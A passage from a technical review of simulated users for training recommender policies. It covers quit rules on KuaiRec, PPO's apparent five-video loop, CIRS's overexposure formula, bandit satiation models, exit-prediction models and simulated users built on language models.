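This reading depends on what coverage means, which Yu and colleagues describe only as the share of the "state-action space" that a policy explores. Their numbers fit the share of the catalogue shown across all test sessions. Coverage can't be a share of all user-video pairs, because DQN's 0.0505 would then be about 237,000 pairs, and 100 test sessions of 16 steps contain only 1,600 recommendations. It can't be an average per session either, because 16 videos are less than 0.5 percent of the catalogue, and DQN's coverage is about 5 percent. If the catalogue meant the 10,728 videos in the training log, PPO would have used about 16 videos, which is still too few for 30 steps without repeats.

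The diversity score provides a more precise check. Thirty recommendations form 435 pairs. In a loop of five, each video appears six times and forms 15 pairs with itself, for a total of 75 pairs. The other 360 pairs contain two different videos, and 360 ÷ 435 is 0.8276, exactly PPO's score. Yu and colleagues give no formula for diversity, but the match suggests that it is the share of pairs with nothing in common.

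Judging from the published figures, PPO therefore seems to have shown every simulated user the same five videos, six times each. Yu and colleagues don't mention loops, and they attribute the low coverage to on-policy methods being "more conservative in exploration". A2C and DORL probably used much the same loop, with a few other videos for some users or in some training rounds. Even with its entropy term, DORL showed only about seven videos in all.

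Yu and colleagues don't state which window the test used, but judging from the loop, it was most likely four, the setting in the 2023 tests. If one shared tag is enough to end the session, five videos can't fill 30 steps with a window of five or more. With a window shorter than four, a smaller loop would have been enough.

A loop could also explain why all five ways of summarizing the session led to nearly the same session length, since a policy can continue a loop using only the last video it showed.

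PPO's loop satisfied the rule but was a poor set of recommendations. It earned 0.64 per video, less than DQN's 0.79, and beat DQN's total only because its sessions lasted almost twice as long. In *ROLeR*'s test, a policy trained on the true rewards earned 1.56 per video even though it couldn't repeat videos. The best loop would differ from user to user, but PPO seems to have learned one that worked for everybody. On-policy training may encourage this, because once a sequence keeps simulated users to the end, the algorithm makes the same videos more likely in the next round.

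### Similar videos with different tags

A session can also be repetitive when every video has a different tag. Suppose a policy shows a basketball game tagged sport, a basketball video game tagged gaming, a review of basketball shoes tagged fashion, an interview with a player tagged celebrity and a player's breakfast tagged food. Someone with no interest in basketball would be bored by the second or third video, but under the quit rule the videos count as five different categories.

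The quit rule can just as easily make the opposite error and treat two different videos as repetitive. A chess match and a ski race may both have the tag "sport", in which case the simulated user would leave at the second one. There are only 31 tags for 3,327 test videos, so each tag has to cover a wide range of content.

VirtualTaobao's rule uses the distance between items instead of labels, so it could in principle detect similar items from different categories. But it works only if people find items that are close together repetitive. A loop would satisfy this rule too if its items were far enough apart and it was longer than the window.

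### When losing the user pays

The session ends at the cap anyway, so repeating a category at the last step before it doesn't shorten the session. In the five-category example, a policy could raise the total from 22.8 to 23.05 by replacing the final travel video, worth 0.65, with a dance video worth 0.90. This works only if the video that triggers the exit still earns its reward. Otherwise, the total falls to 22.15.

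The policy also needs a way to detect the last step. Gao and colleagues built DORL's state from the average of the most recent items and their rewards, without a step count. In a steady loop, the state is the same at step 30 as at step 25, so the policy can't delay its repeat until the end.

Earlier in the session, a policy may still gain by losing the user if one video is good enough. Suppose it can show a video that earns r_high and ends the session, or one that earns r_low and lets the session continue. Ending the session brings the higher return when

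r_high > r_low + γV

where V is the discounted return the policy expects from the next step on. The table evaluates this condition for a user who would give the same reward, r, for the safe video and for every later one. It uses the discount factor of 0.9 from the experiment by Corcoll and colleagues. The last column applies the same condition to the test score, which has no discount.

| Steps left after this one | Ending pays in training if r_high exceeds | Ending raises the test score if r_high exceeds |
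|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 r | 1 r |
| 1 | 1.9 r | 2 r |
| 2 | 2.7 r | 3 r |
| 5 | 4.7 r | 6 r |
| 10 | 6.9 r | 11 r |
| 29 | 9.6 r | 30 r |

With clicks as rewards, a video can earn at most 1. If the average video earns 0.5, giving up the rest of the session for one video can be worthwhile only at the last step or the one before it. Watch ratios have no such limit, but a video that ended the session at the start would have to earn almost ten times the usual reward to make up for the rewards lost. A policy that can keep users to the end therefore rarely benefits from deliberately ending the session.

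However, V depends on the policy. If a half-trained policy is likely to lose the user after one more video, V is small, so a video worth twice the usual reward justifies ending the session now. This could slow learning, because avoiding exits brings less reward until the policy has learned to keep a session going.

A policy may also accept a risk of exit. If showing the better video ends the session with probability p, the condition becomes

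r_high − r_low > pγV

This might explain why the policy trained on the true rewards in *ROLeR* averaged only 23.6 steps. With six steps left and 1.56 per video, γV is about 6.6 if that policy also used a discount of 0.9. A video certain to end the session would then be worth showing only if its watch ratio were above 8, but a 10 percent risk of exit would be worth taking for a reward only 0.66 higher than the alternative's. The policy could have faced that kind of risk if its summary of the session didn't show clearly which tags were still in the window.

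### Making loops harder

The simplest remedy is to ban repeated videos, as in the 2023 tests. A ban works less well for music, because people often want to hear a song again.

Even with a ban on repeating videos, the policy can rotate through five categories with a new video each time. In the example, this earns the same 22.8. The user gets six different dance videos instead of the same one six times, but never sees a video from KuaiRec's other 26 categories. A policy could also send the same 30 videos to every user.

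A longer window requires a longer loop, but even with a window of 10, each video in the loop can appear two or three times in 30 steps. Only a window of 29 would rule out loops in a 30-step session, and it would require 30 videos with no tags in common. KuaiRec has 31 tags and many videos have several, so such a set may not exist. Long windows also make the simulated users less realistic, because the users leave over one dance video they saw many videos ago.

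Researchers could also report coverage and diversity next to the score. Coverage revealed the loops in the 2024 results, but it would not reveal loops that differ from user to user. If each of 100 test users received a separate loop of five videos, with no videos shared between users, coverage would be 0.15, higher than any policy in the table achieved.

Diversity is even less sensitive to repetition. If it is the share of pairs of recommended videos with nothing in common, a loop of five unrelated videos scores at least 0.80 however long the session lasts. PPO scored 0.83 and DQN 0.90, and Yu and colleagues concluded that all the methods performed similarly on this measure. Their novelty score doesn't reveal the loop either, since PG scored higher with about five different videos (2.98) than DQN did with about 168 (2.64).

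A more direct measure would be the number of different videos in a session divided by the total number shown. PPO's loop would score 0.17, and a session without repeats would score 1. Calculating the same ratio for categories would detect a policy that shows new videos but rotates through five categories.

These measures would also help interpret the masks in the 2026 experiment. Corcoll and colleagues list catalogue coverage and diversity within a session as measures for films, but for the masked policies on KuaiRand they report only total reward, session length and reward per step. The mask with the true rule lets a video return once it has left the window, so the 30-step sessions under that mask could contain anywhere from 11 to 30 different videos.

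### Does a crude rule still rank policies usefully?

Supporters of simple quit rules could reply that a test can be useful without realistic users, as long as better policies score higher. The rule does expose recommenders such as epsilon-greedy, which mostly show the top-scoring videos. Because the rule and a ban on repeats applied equally to every method, Zhang and colleagues could show that correcting the user model's scores raised the total reward.

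The ranking is less reliable among policies that have learned to avoid exits. On KuaiRec, DORL earned far more reward than a plain actor-critic policy in the 2023 test, which banned repeats, but less than plain A2C in the 2024 test, which evidently allowed them. The ban may not be the only reason the order reversed, but a loop removes most of DORL's advantage, because a method that encourages variety can add little if five videos are enough to keep everyone watching.

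The 2024 ranking also puts PPO well above DQN. For a real short-video app, it's far from clear that a policy that recommends only five videos is better than one that recommends 168, even if some simulated users leave the second one early. A2C may lead PPO only because it found a more popular handful of videos.

A hand-built loop would be a useful baseline for such tests. Researchers could choose five categories, take the video in each with the highest average watch ratio in the log, and show these five videos in rotation to every user. If the videos share no tags, the loop will always reach 30 steps with a window of four. If a learned policy can't get more reward than this loop, the test hasn't shown any benefit from personalization or planning.

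## User models with a term for overexposure

A quit rule penalizes repetition by ending the session. A user model can also penalize it by lowering the reward for each repeated item, and CIRS, whose field study and quit rule appear in earlier sections, mainly works this way. Gao and colleagues gave it a term that lowers predicted satisfaction when a user has recently seen similar items, so a policy trained on it loses reward for repetition even if the simulated user stays.

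### The formula

CIRS starts from a static score, y, which is DeepFM's prediction of the user's intrinsic interest in an item. The overexposure effect, e, then lowers it:

predicted satisfaction = y ÷ (1 + e)

e = α × β × the sum, over earlier items in the session, of exp(−distance × time since that item ÷ τ)

Each earlier item adds between 0 and 1 to the sum, and adds more if it is recent or similar to the new one. The temperature τ sets how slowly an item's influence fades. α is the user's sensitivity to repetition, and β is the item's "unendurableness". The paper's example is that people may tolerate a run of classical music better than a run of pop, which would give classical pieces a lower β.

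For Kuaishou videos, distance is the Hamming distance between tags, which counts mismatches. For VirtualTaobao, it is the Euclidean distance used in the quit rule. The model learns α and β together with DeepFM's parameters from the log, and a PPO policy then trains on the predicted satisfaction.

### Recomputing the effect during training

During training, the overexposure term e has to reflect what the policy has shown, not what a user saw in 2020, so CIRS recalculates the sum from the policy's own session. It also multiplies the result by a factor γ*, which Gao and colleagues fixed at 10 to adjust the scale. Time is now measured in steps instead of seconds, so the formula needs a new temperature, τ*, which they found by trying many values.

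The table shows five videos in a row with the same tags, for a user whose interest y is 0.90, assuming α × β is 0.05.

| Video | e with the fitted values | Predicted satisfaction | e in policy training | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2nd | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 3rd | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 4th | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| 5th | 0.20 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.30 |

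In this example the fitted model predicts a mild decline, while the policy trains against a steep one. The log determines which users and videos are more sensitive, but the overall strength of the effect depends on a number the researchers chose.

Gao and colleagues call the recalculation a causal intervention and write it as do(E = e*). In causal inference, this notation means setting a quantity to a value instead of observing it. The program sets the overexposure effect according to the simulated session, so it can predict whether the user would still like a dance video after four others.

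In practice, this means entering a new history into a fitted formula, which is possible with any model that takes the user's history as an input. The answer is correct only if α and β measure the effect of repetition on people. If they reflect something else, such as the habits of heavy users, the intervention carries that error into training. The paper acknowledges that this step, unlike most causal methods in the field, doesn't aim to remove confounders, the outside causes that make two things rise or fall together.

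### Videos with identical tags never fade

The formula's exponent multiplies time by the distance between two videos. When the videos have identical tags, that distance is zero, so the exponent is zero and the earlier video counts fully however long ago the user saw it. A dance video seen an hour ago lowers the next dance video's score as much as one seen a minute ago. This contradicts the paper's field study, in which users were more satisfied after a longer gap between videos with the same tag.

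The published formula may not match the program exactly. According to the paper, setting both temperatures to zero removes the effect, but in the formula, no temperature can remove it for identical tags.

As written, the formula rewards a balance of categories over the session but does not reward spacing out videos from the same category. In the earlier example, the user's scores for five categories run from 0.90 for dance down to 0.65 for travel. Suppose each earlier video in the same category adds 0.5 to e, as in the table, and videos in other categories add nothing. The best 30 videos are then seven of dance, six each of comedy and sport, five each of cooking and travel, and one more of dance, comedy or cooking. Without discounting, the model predicts the same total for these videos in any order, even with all the dance videos in a row.

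With discounting, the best order runs from the highest predicted satisfaction to the lowest. The session starts with one video from each category, but the third dance video comes at step 10, four steps after the second. A user with a window of four leaves at that video, though a user with a window of three can stay for all 30 steps.

If videos from other categories also add to e, the formula can even favour showing each category in a block. Take two dance and two comedy videos, each with an interest of 1. Suppose an earlier video from the same category always adds 1 to e, while one from the other category adds 0.5 after one step, 0.25 after two, and half as much again with each further step. Showing both dance videos first gives a total of 2.49, while alternating gives 2.45 because it puts videos from different categories closer together.

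The overexposure term has an advantage over KuaiEnv's quit rule, which a policy can avoid triggering by repeating a short loop of videos. In a loop of two videos over 100 steps, each video is shown 50 times. If each earlier showing adds 0.5 to the term, the model's prediction for a video worth 0.90 falls to about 0.04 by its last showing, so training on CIRS gives a policy an incentive to leave the loop.

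However, the term relies on tags, like the quit rule. *SR-Agent* (2026) describes an e-commerce feed that repeated massage hammers, manual massagers and fitness massage tools. These products serve the same need, but the shop filed them in different branches of its catalogue, so its rule against repeated categories didn't apply. A distance based on tags would also treat them as different items.

### What the term added in the 2022 tests

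To test the term, Gao and colleagues trained the same PPO policy with and without it. In VirtualTaobao, with sessions of up to 50 steps, the version with the term settled at the highest total of any method. Without the term, the total rose at first, then became unstable and fell with further training.

This apparently strong support for the term may not come from anything the model learned about satiation. In VirtualTaobao, the policy's recommendations don't affect what the shopper does next, so if the 100,000 logged interactions used for training came from the same simulator, they contain no satiation to learn. The term could still have helped as a general penalty on similar items, since the quit rule there ends sessions when items are too similar.

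In KuaiEnv, the user left after two consecutive videos with a shared tag, and sessions could last at most 100 steps. The versions with and without the overexposure term both reached that limit after about 160 rounds of training, so the term made no lasting difference to session length. At about 180 rounds, the version with the term began to earn more reward per step, which gave it the higher total.

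The paper mentions no repeated training runs, so one late rise could be luck. But the version with the term also earned more per step in a second KuaiEnv test that capped sessions at 30 steps, which makes luck less likely. In VirtualTaobao, with a cap of 10 steps and a more tolerant user, the two versions performed about equally.

The gain in KuaiEnv came from reward per step, which is odd because KuaiEnv's rewards don't fall with repetition, so the overexposure term makes predictions less accurate there. Perhaps the penalty pushed the policy to try more videos, some of which were better. Counting the different videos in each session would help to check this, but the paper reports only total reward, session length and reward per step.

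The researchers then made users stricter, with a longer window in KuaiEnv and a larger distance limit in VirtualTaobao. CIRS beat the simpler recommenders when users were tolerant. With a window of four or more, both PPO versions did no better than those recommenders, and with a window of five they did worse than DeepFM alone, which drew videos at random but was more likely to pick those with higher scores. The same happened in VirtualTaobao at distance limits of 4 and 5, although at 5 every session ends by the third recommendation anyway.

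The researchers' explanation is that picky users leave no room to explore. That may be part of the reason, but in the 2023 test a plain actor-critic policy lasted far longer than the simple recommenders on KuaiRec with a window of four. A term that balances categories without spacing them out would also fail as the window grows. The real data have 31 tags instead of the five in the example above, so the failure may begin at four for a different reason.

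According to the paper, CIRS still did better than the version without the term as users became stricter, so the term helped. The experiment can't show whether learning the term from the log mattered. One way to test this would be to train a policy with a fixed, hand-set penalty for repeated tags, the same for every user and video. If that policy did as well as CIRS, the learned sensitivities would have added no benefit.

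### Models in which enjoyment recovers

Other models let enjoyment return after a break. Many come from research on bandits, problems in which a program repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it doesn't know. One is the satiation model from Leqi and colleagues described earlier, known as rebounding bandits. In recharging bandits, introduced by Immorlica and Kleinberg in 2018, the reward depends on how long ago the program last chose the option. *NeurWIN* (2021) uses a formula of this type:

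reward = θ₀ × (1 − exp(−θ₁z))

Here z is the number of steps since the last choice, θ₀ is the reward after a full recovery, and θ₁ sets the speed of recovery. The next table compares what the three models predict for a fifth dance video after four in a row.

| Model | Shown immediately | After one other video | After ten other videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRS, identical tags | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
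| Rebounding | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Recharging | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

All three rows start from a fresh reward of 0.90. CIRS adds 0.5 to e for each earlier dance video and nothing for other videos. The rebounding model uses ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.90, and the recharging model closes half of the remaining gap at each step.

The recharging model tracks only the time since an option was last shown, so it predicts the same reward after one dance video as after twenty. Leqi and colleagues' rebounding model accounts for the number of showings but treats each option separately, so it can't represent their example of a diner who is tired of one pizzeria and would probably avoid another. CIRS can represent this because it uses distances between items to let similar ones affect each other. A better user model would combine this effect of similarity with recovery.

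*Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023) describes one variant in which the reward stops rising after a certain delay. In another, called blocking bandits, an option always gives the same average reward but becomes unavailable for a known number of rounds after each use. KuaiEnv's window is similar, except that it allows the repeat and then ends the session.

An earlier paper, *Show Me the Money* (2014), multiplies the chance that a user buys an item by β raised to the power M, where β is between 0 and 1. M is higher when the user has seen recommendations from the same class more often or more recently.

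*Just in Time Recommendations* (Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues, 2015) models a music listener who switches between high interest in an item and boredom with it. Bored listeners move on to other songs and come back once their interest has recovered. Unlike the formulas above, this model can represent a sudden loss of interest as well as a gradual one.

Most of these models only let repetition lower enjoyment, so they can't represent the growing desire for similar items that Woolley and Sharif found. The addiction formula from Xu and colleagues can, because past watching raises enjoyment when its weight w is positive, as it was in both of their datasets. But very few past videos have much effect. As printed, the formula gives the first video of a session a weight of 0.1, the second 0.01 and the third 0.001, so later videos barely count. If the researchers meant to count backwards from the current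 video, only the last one or two matter.

Recovery also makes it harder to choose the best sequence, as in the earlier example with two songs. Leqi and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to compute the best 30-step plan for five options. Planning at most 15 steps at a time took under 2 seconds and gave almost as much reward, so this difficulty is manageable when there are few options.

### Can a log reveal satiation?

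All of these models require an estimate of how quickly people tire. CIRS estimates its sensitivities from an ordinary Kuaishou log, in which nobody randomised repetition, so a user's tastes affect both how much repetition they see and how they respond to it. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) explains that preferences determine what a system recommends, through past behaviour, and also how the user responds now. This confounding can hide satiation, as with the dance fans described earlier, or create a false appearance of it, as with the users who swipe quickly.

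Recording more data doesn't automatically solve this. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, show that common practices such as feature engineering can cause the same bias even when the log is complete, because they leave recorded information out of the model. CIRS accounts for a user's recent views, but not for why Kuaishou's recommender chose those videos.

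The formula has another problem if exposure varies little. Suppose every dance video in a user's log follows exactly one other, and the user always watches 45 percent of it. Three sets of values fit this log perfectly:

| Interest y | Effect of each earlier dance video | Prediction after one | Prediction for the first | Prediction for the fifth in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
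| 0.90 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 1.35 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

Telling which is right requires sessions with different amounts of repetition. Repetition does vary in real logs, but that variation comes from the recommender and from users' own behaviour, so using it reintroduces the confounding.

The way CIRS learns from Kuaishou's log may make the problem worse. Its loss function rewards the model for ranking a video from the log above a sampled alternative, and the recorded watch ratio doesn't appear in the published formula. Suppose a dance fan watches a fourth dance video in a row, and the sampled alternative is a cooking video. If each of the first three dance videos adds 0.5 to e, the fourth, with an interest of 0.90, scores 0.36, while the cooking video, with an interest of 0.70, keeps its full score. The loss function penalizes this ranking, and the model can correct it by reducing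 the user's sensitivity, even if the fan enjoyed the fourth video less than the first.

Gao and colleagues found that α was higher for more active users, and β for more popular videos. They infer that active users get bored more easily because they have seen more similar content. But it would be strange for the people who watch the most to tire the fastest. Another possible reason is that the model has more data on these users, so training moves their α further from its starting value.

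Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation*, used Kuaishou data from tens of millions of users to count how many videos from one category a user had watched. They then compared the next video in that category with nearby videos from other categories. After many views of one category, users were less likely to watch another video from it, and the rate was consistently lower than for the other categories. General tiredness or fast swiping should affect both kinds of video, so the difference is stronger evidence of satiation than the CIRS field study. But the recommender may have shown the best videos in each category first, in which case the later ones would do worse even with a user who never tired of the category.

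Leqi and colleagues repeat each option on purpose instead of relying on existing logs. In the earlier example, an item's reward falls from 3 to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The losses compared with the first showing are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and each after the first is half the previous loss plus 1.5. The factor of one half is ρ, the share of satiation that carries over, and dividing 1.5 by ρ gives λ = 3. When responses are noisy, the method fits a straight line to many pairs of consecutive losses.

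For 400 recommendations among five options, the procedure shows each option about 11 times in a row before it starts planning. Real users might leave during this phase, but the model doesn't account for that possibility.

A gentler method is to randomise the order and keep the amount of repetition the same. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, using comics from five series. Their team includes all four researchers behind rebounding bandits. Online participants were paid to rate each comic from 1 to 9. One group saw the series in a repeating cycle and another saw them in longer runs, with the same number of comics from each series. The average rating of one series differed by 0.57 points between the two orders (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84).

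Because each person was randomly assigned an order, tastes and habits can't explain the difference. It appeared within half an hour, so a fixed score for each user and series is wrong even over a short session. The researchers chose comics partly because people have few strong preferences about them, so the study is still very different from a short-video app. A platform could run a similar experiment by shuffling the next 20 videos it had already selected for each user.

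### Fatigue models in live services

Li and colleagues also built a recommender, FRec, that estimates fatigue from a user's recent history and subtracts it from an item's score. It compares videos using learned lists of numbers instead of tags, so it can distinguish a video of a panda eating bamboo from one about renting pandas from Britain. Logs contain no explicit signal of fatigue, so the researchers create one by replacing some of the user's recent videos with copies of the next video and training the model to predict more fatigue for the altered history. They therefore build in the assumption that repetition is tiring, rather than having the model learn it from users.

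In a seven-day test with millions of Kuaishou users, FRec increased time in the app by 0.30 percent and the number of videos watched by 0.47 percent, compared with an earlier recommender. Users also watched videos from 0.41 percent more categories. The two recommenders differ in other ways, so modeling fatigue may not account for the whole gain. In tests on recorded Kuaishou data, removing the altered histories hurt accuracy more than removing any other part of FRec, but this was not true on Taobao data. Li and colleagues point out that shoppers often view the same product page several times without tiring of it.

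*Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a correction tested on YouTube. The system adjusts predicted satisfaction according to how often and how recently a viewer has watched similar material. In live tests, people spent less time on familiar content, while total watch time stayed the same or rose slightly. The correction addresses bias in the predicted scores but doesn't model how a viewer tires during a session.

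Instagram uses a simpler penalty for notifications. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes multiplying a notification's score by 1 − w for each feature, such as author or type, in which it resembles a recent notification, where w is that feature's weight. With weights of 0.4 for author and 0.2 for type, a notification that repeats both keeps 48 percent of its score. Meta reports fewer notifications and a higher click rate but gives no figures. In this basic version, five recent notifications from the same friend lower the score no more than one does. Meta plans to make the penalty depend on their number and timing.

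## Models that predict when a user will leave

The overexposure term in CIRS lowers the reward for repetition, but it doesn't end the session. Developers can fit an exit model to the ends of logged sessions instead of writing a quit rule by hand. After each recommendation, the model estimates the probability that the user leaves, and the training program ends the simulated session with that probability.

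### When a lower-scoring item is worth more

If the user leaves after the first item with probability q₁, after the second with probability q₂, and so on, the expected total reward is

r₁ + (1 − q₁)r₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)r₃ + …

Each reward counts only if the user has stayed through all the earlier items. If every item carries the same exit risk q, the expected total reward is the discounted return with γ = 1 − q, and the best policy under a static user model still shows the top-scoring item at every step. Exit changes the best policy only if the risk depends on what the policy shows.

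Suppose each dance video earns a reward of 0.90 and drives away 30 percent of the users who see it, while each cooking video earns 0.70 and drives away 10 percent. In a session with no maximum length, the expected total from showing only one kind of video is its reward divided by the probability that the user leaves after watching it, which is 3 for dance and 7 for cooking. With a cap of 30 videos, the totals are 3.0 and 6.7.

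By the earlier condition for risking an exit, cooking is the better choice whenever the rest of the session is worth more than 0.20 ÷ 0.20 = 1. This holds until the last two steps, so the best plan is 28 cooking videos followed by two dance videos.

An exit model discourages repetition only if it takes recent items into account. If each video carries a fixed risk that the user will leave, the tenth cooking video in a row is no riskier than the first, so the model can still favor repetitive sessions, as a static user model does. If the risk is instead 5 percent after the first video or a change of category, and 30 percent after another video from the same category, alternating dance and cooking over 30 steps gives an expected total reward of about 12.6, compared with 3.75 for dance alone.

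### Departing bandits

Departing bandits, a mathematical model from Ben-Porat and colleagues, has fixed exit risks of this kind. Each user belongs to a type. For each type and category, the model has a probability P that the user clicks and a probability Λ that a user who doesn't click leaves. A click earns a reward of 1, and a user who clicks always stays. The exit risk of a recommendation is therefore Λ(1 − P).

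If all users are of one type, the best policy recommends a single category forever, the one with the highest value of

P ÷ (Λ(1 − P))

This score is reward divided by exit risk, as in the dance and cooking example. If 60 percent of users click on a category and half of the rest leave, the exit risk is 20 percent and the score is 3. If 50 percent click and a tenth of the rest leave, the exit risk is 5 percent and the score is 10.

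When there are several types of user, the recommender has to infer each user's type from their clicks. Ben-Porat and colleagues studied two types and two categories, with users who leave at the first item they don't click. They proved that there is always a best policy that switches category at most once. In their example, 40 percent of users are type x, who click on category 1 half the time and on category 2 40 percent of the time. For type y, the rates are 28 and 39 percent. The best policy shows category 2 seven times and then only category 1, because each click on category 2 makes it slightly more likely that the user is type x. Switching gains about one click per 80,000 users over showing only category 2.

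Users in this model leave because they dislike a recommendation. They never get bored of seeing similar ones, so a user who has clicked on 50 sports articles is exactly as likely to click on the next one as on the first. The best policies therefore remain highly repetitive.

### An exit model for online shopping

In *Maximizing Cumulative User Engagement in Sequential Recommendation* (2020), Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, fitted an exit model to 15 days of shopping logs. The model includes repetition through inputs such as how often the user has seen and clicked on the current item's category. Another input is how many items the user has browsed.

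The log recorded the last set of items a user saw before leaving, but not which item, if any, caused the exit. The researchers handled this with multi-instance learning, a method for data labeled by group. They assumed that a user who kept browsing liked at least one item in the set, and that a user who left liked none. From each set after which the user kept browsing, the method picks the item that the current model scores highest. It then retrains the model on these items and repeats until the picks stop changing.

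The exit model's accuracy, measured by AUC, was 0.8376, compared with 0.8259 for a version that gave every item its set's label. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Planning requires accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking, because errors in the probabilities multiply over a session. If the true exit risk is 5 percent per item, 21 percent of users stay past 30 items, but a predicted risk of 7 percent would put that share at 11 percent. Zhao and colleagues therefore calibrated the model by fitting a curve that converts its scores into probabilities. This reduced the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error, from 0.60 to 0.008.

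One published average exit probability was 0.73 per item, for sessions that lasted 57 items on average. This is hard to believe, because at that probability a typical user would leave after one or two items. The figure may come from scores before calibration.

The planner chooses items by working backwards from the last step, as in the dance and cooking example. It tracks only the step number, so the exit risk of a tenth dance item can't depend on the nine before it in the same plan. Although the exit model counts past exposure to a category, the planner can't use that count to avoid repetition within a plan. The basic version can even choose the same item repeatedly, so the researchers had to add an approximate method for services that forbid this.

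In an offline test of 20-step plans, the planner got more than twice as many clicks as a greedy method that always chose the items most likely to be clicked. Its click rate was lower (0.29 versus 0.37), but users browsed about three times as many items. The test calculated these results from the model's own probabilities, so it couldn't reveal errors in those probabilities.

A one-week live test provides better evidence. The planner brought 7.6 percent more clicks than the greedy method, and users browsed 5.9 percent more items. Clicks per item rose by about 1.5 percent, although the offline test had predicted a large fall. Without multi-instance learning, the planner increased both clicks and items browsed by only 3.7 percent. The test shows that predicting exit can help a recommender, but it does not show that the benefit came from less repetition.

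### RecoMind

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used predicted exits to train a policy at Pinterest by reinforcement learning. The simulator was an existing recommendation model that had learned from 700 million video sessions to predict whether a user would save a video, watch it, watch at least 10 seconds, hide it or leave. The model takes recent videos and the user's responses as inputs, so it isn't a static user model and could learn that repetition drives people away if the log contains enough examples.

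The simulated session ends only if the predicted probability of exit exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. This can produce very different sessions from drawing exits at random according to their predicted probability. The students in *WatchLens* left the site after about 3 percent of videos. An accurate model of such users would rarely predict an exit probability above 0.5 for any one video, so this threshold would almost never end their sessions.

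The policy's reward is the predicted probability that the user saves the video. Exit matters only because it cuts off later rewards. Ben Ayed and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.75, so if every video has the same chance of a save, all the later videos in a long session are together worth about three times the current one. The policy therefore loses little discounted reward if the user gets bored 20 videos later.

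The live test covered 40 million users and compared the policy with one that always showed the video most likely to be saved. The table shows the change in each measure, first in simulation and then in the live test.

| Measure | Simulation | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +4.8% | +3.69% |

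Sessions with at least ten interactions also became 4.7 percent more common. But video saves rose less than views, so saves per view fell by about 5 percent.

The researchers found no change in diversity, so more varied recommendations probably don't explain the longer sessions. They tested the system without some of its parts, such as its initial training and its method of exploration, but not without exit prediction, so the gains could come from other aspects of planning ahead.

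### Language-model users that can leave

Simulated users based on language models can read item descriptions and give reasons for their choices, but not all of them can leave. The simulator in *Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) requires the user to choose one of the items shown. PsyBer-Agent has a fatigue term that depends partly on how similar recent items are, but its users can only click or skip.

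Some simulated users can leave, but a hand-written rule influences when they do. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user a fatigue budget because the users explored too much without one. In the paper's examples, the budget is 30 points. Moving to the next page uses 2, and watching and rating a film uses 10. Actions use fewer points when the user is interested in the current page, and the user leaves when the budget runs out. The rule doesn't consider how many categories the user sees, so a dance fan whose interest never falls would stay longer on a feed of dance videos than on a varied one.

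*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) presents ContextSim, which relies more on the language model's judgement. Before each action, the model estimates the user's fatigue, curiosity and boredom, then chooses whether to click, scroll or exit.

Several teams have compared such simulators with real people. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on recorded shopping sessions and counted the pages visited in each session.

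| User | Pages per session |
|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 5.3 |
| AlignUSER | 5.1 |
| SimUSER | 4.6 |
| Agent4Rec | 4.0 |
| RecAgent | 3.5 |

The three earlier simulators stopped too soon, whereas the fatigue budget was a response to excessive exploration. AlignUSER's average is close to the human one, but a simulator that always left after page five would do almost as well, so matching the average is a weak test of whether a simulator captures why users leave.

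Bougie and colleagues tested ContextSim on 55 past A/B tests, in which a food recommendation platform had shown real users different versions of its recommender. ContextSim's predictions of the average number of pages visited correlated more strongly with the real results than those of earlier simulators. They then used it to choose settings for a live recommender, and the average page at which users left rose from 3.21 to 4.15. The simulator can therefore help predict which version will keep people longer, though its simulated users may still leave for different reasons than real people do.

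Zhang and colleagues compared 500 users simulated by PsyBer-Agent with 500 real ones. The click rates were 29.6 and 30.0 percent, but the comparison didn't measure fatigue. The researchers also caution that their results don't establish the psychological validity of the simulator's internal states.

In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem in Agent4Rec and SimUSER. Both simulators give each user an activity level, which is supposed to control how long they browse but not what they like. The team varied this level while showing lists of 20 films, best matches first. The table gives the results for Agent4Rec.

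| Well-matched films in the list | Activity level | Pages viewed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Low | 1.00 | 3.18 |
| Half | High | 3.10 | 7.44 |
| One in ten | Low | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| One in ten | High | 3.89 | 6.51 |

Active simulated users reported about twice as much satisfaction with a bad list as inactive ones did with a good list. Active users also viewed more pages of the bad list than of the good one. But in real film ratings, Kim and colleagues found that more active users gave lower ratings on average. A developer comparing recommenders by these simulated scores could end up measuring the activity levels in the prompts.

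The team's remedy compares each page with the user's history by how often the page's items belong to the user's five favourite categories. The user must leave after two poor pages in a row, whatever their activity level. But a page filled with a single favourite category can get the best label, and the user must then stay for at least one more page. KuaiEnv's quit rule would end the session at the second item from that category.

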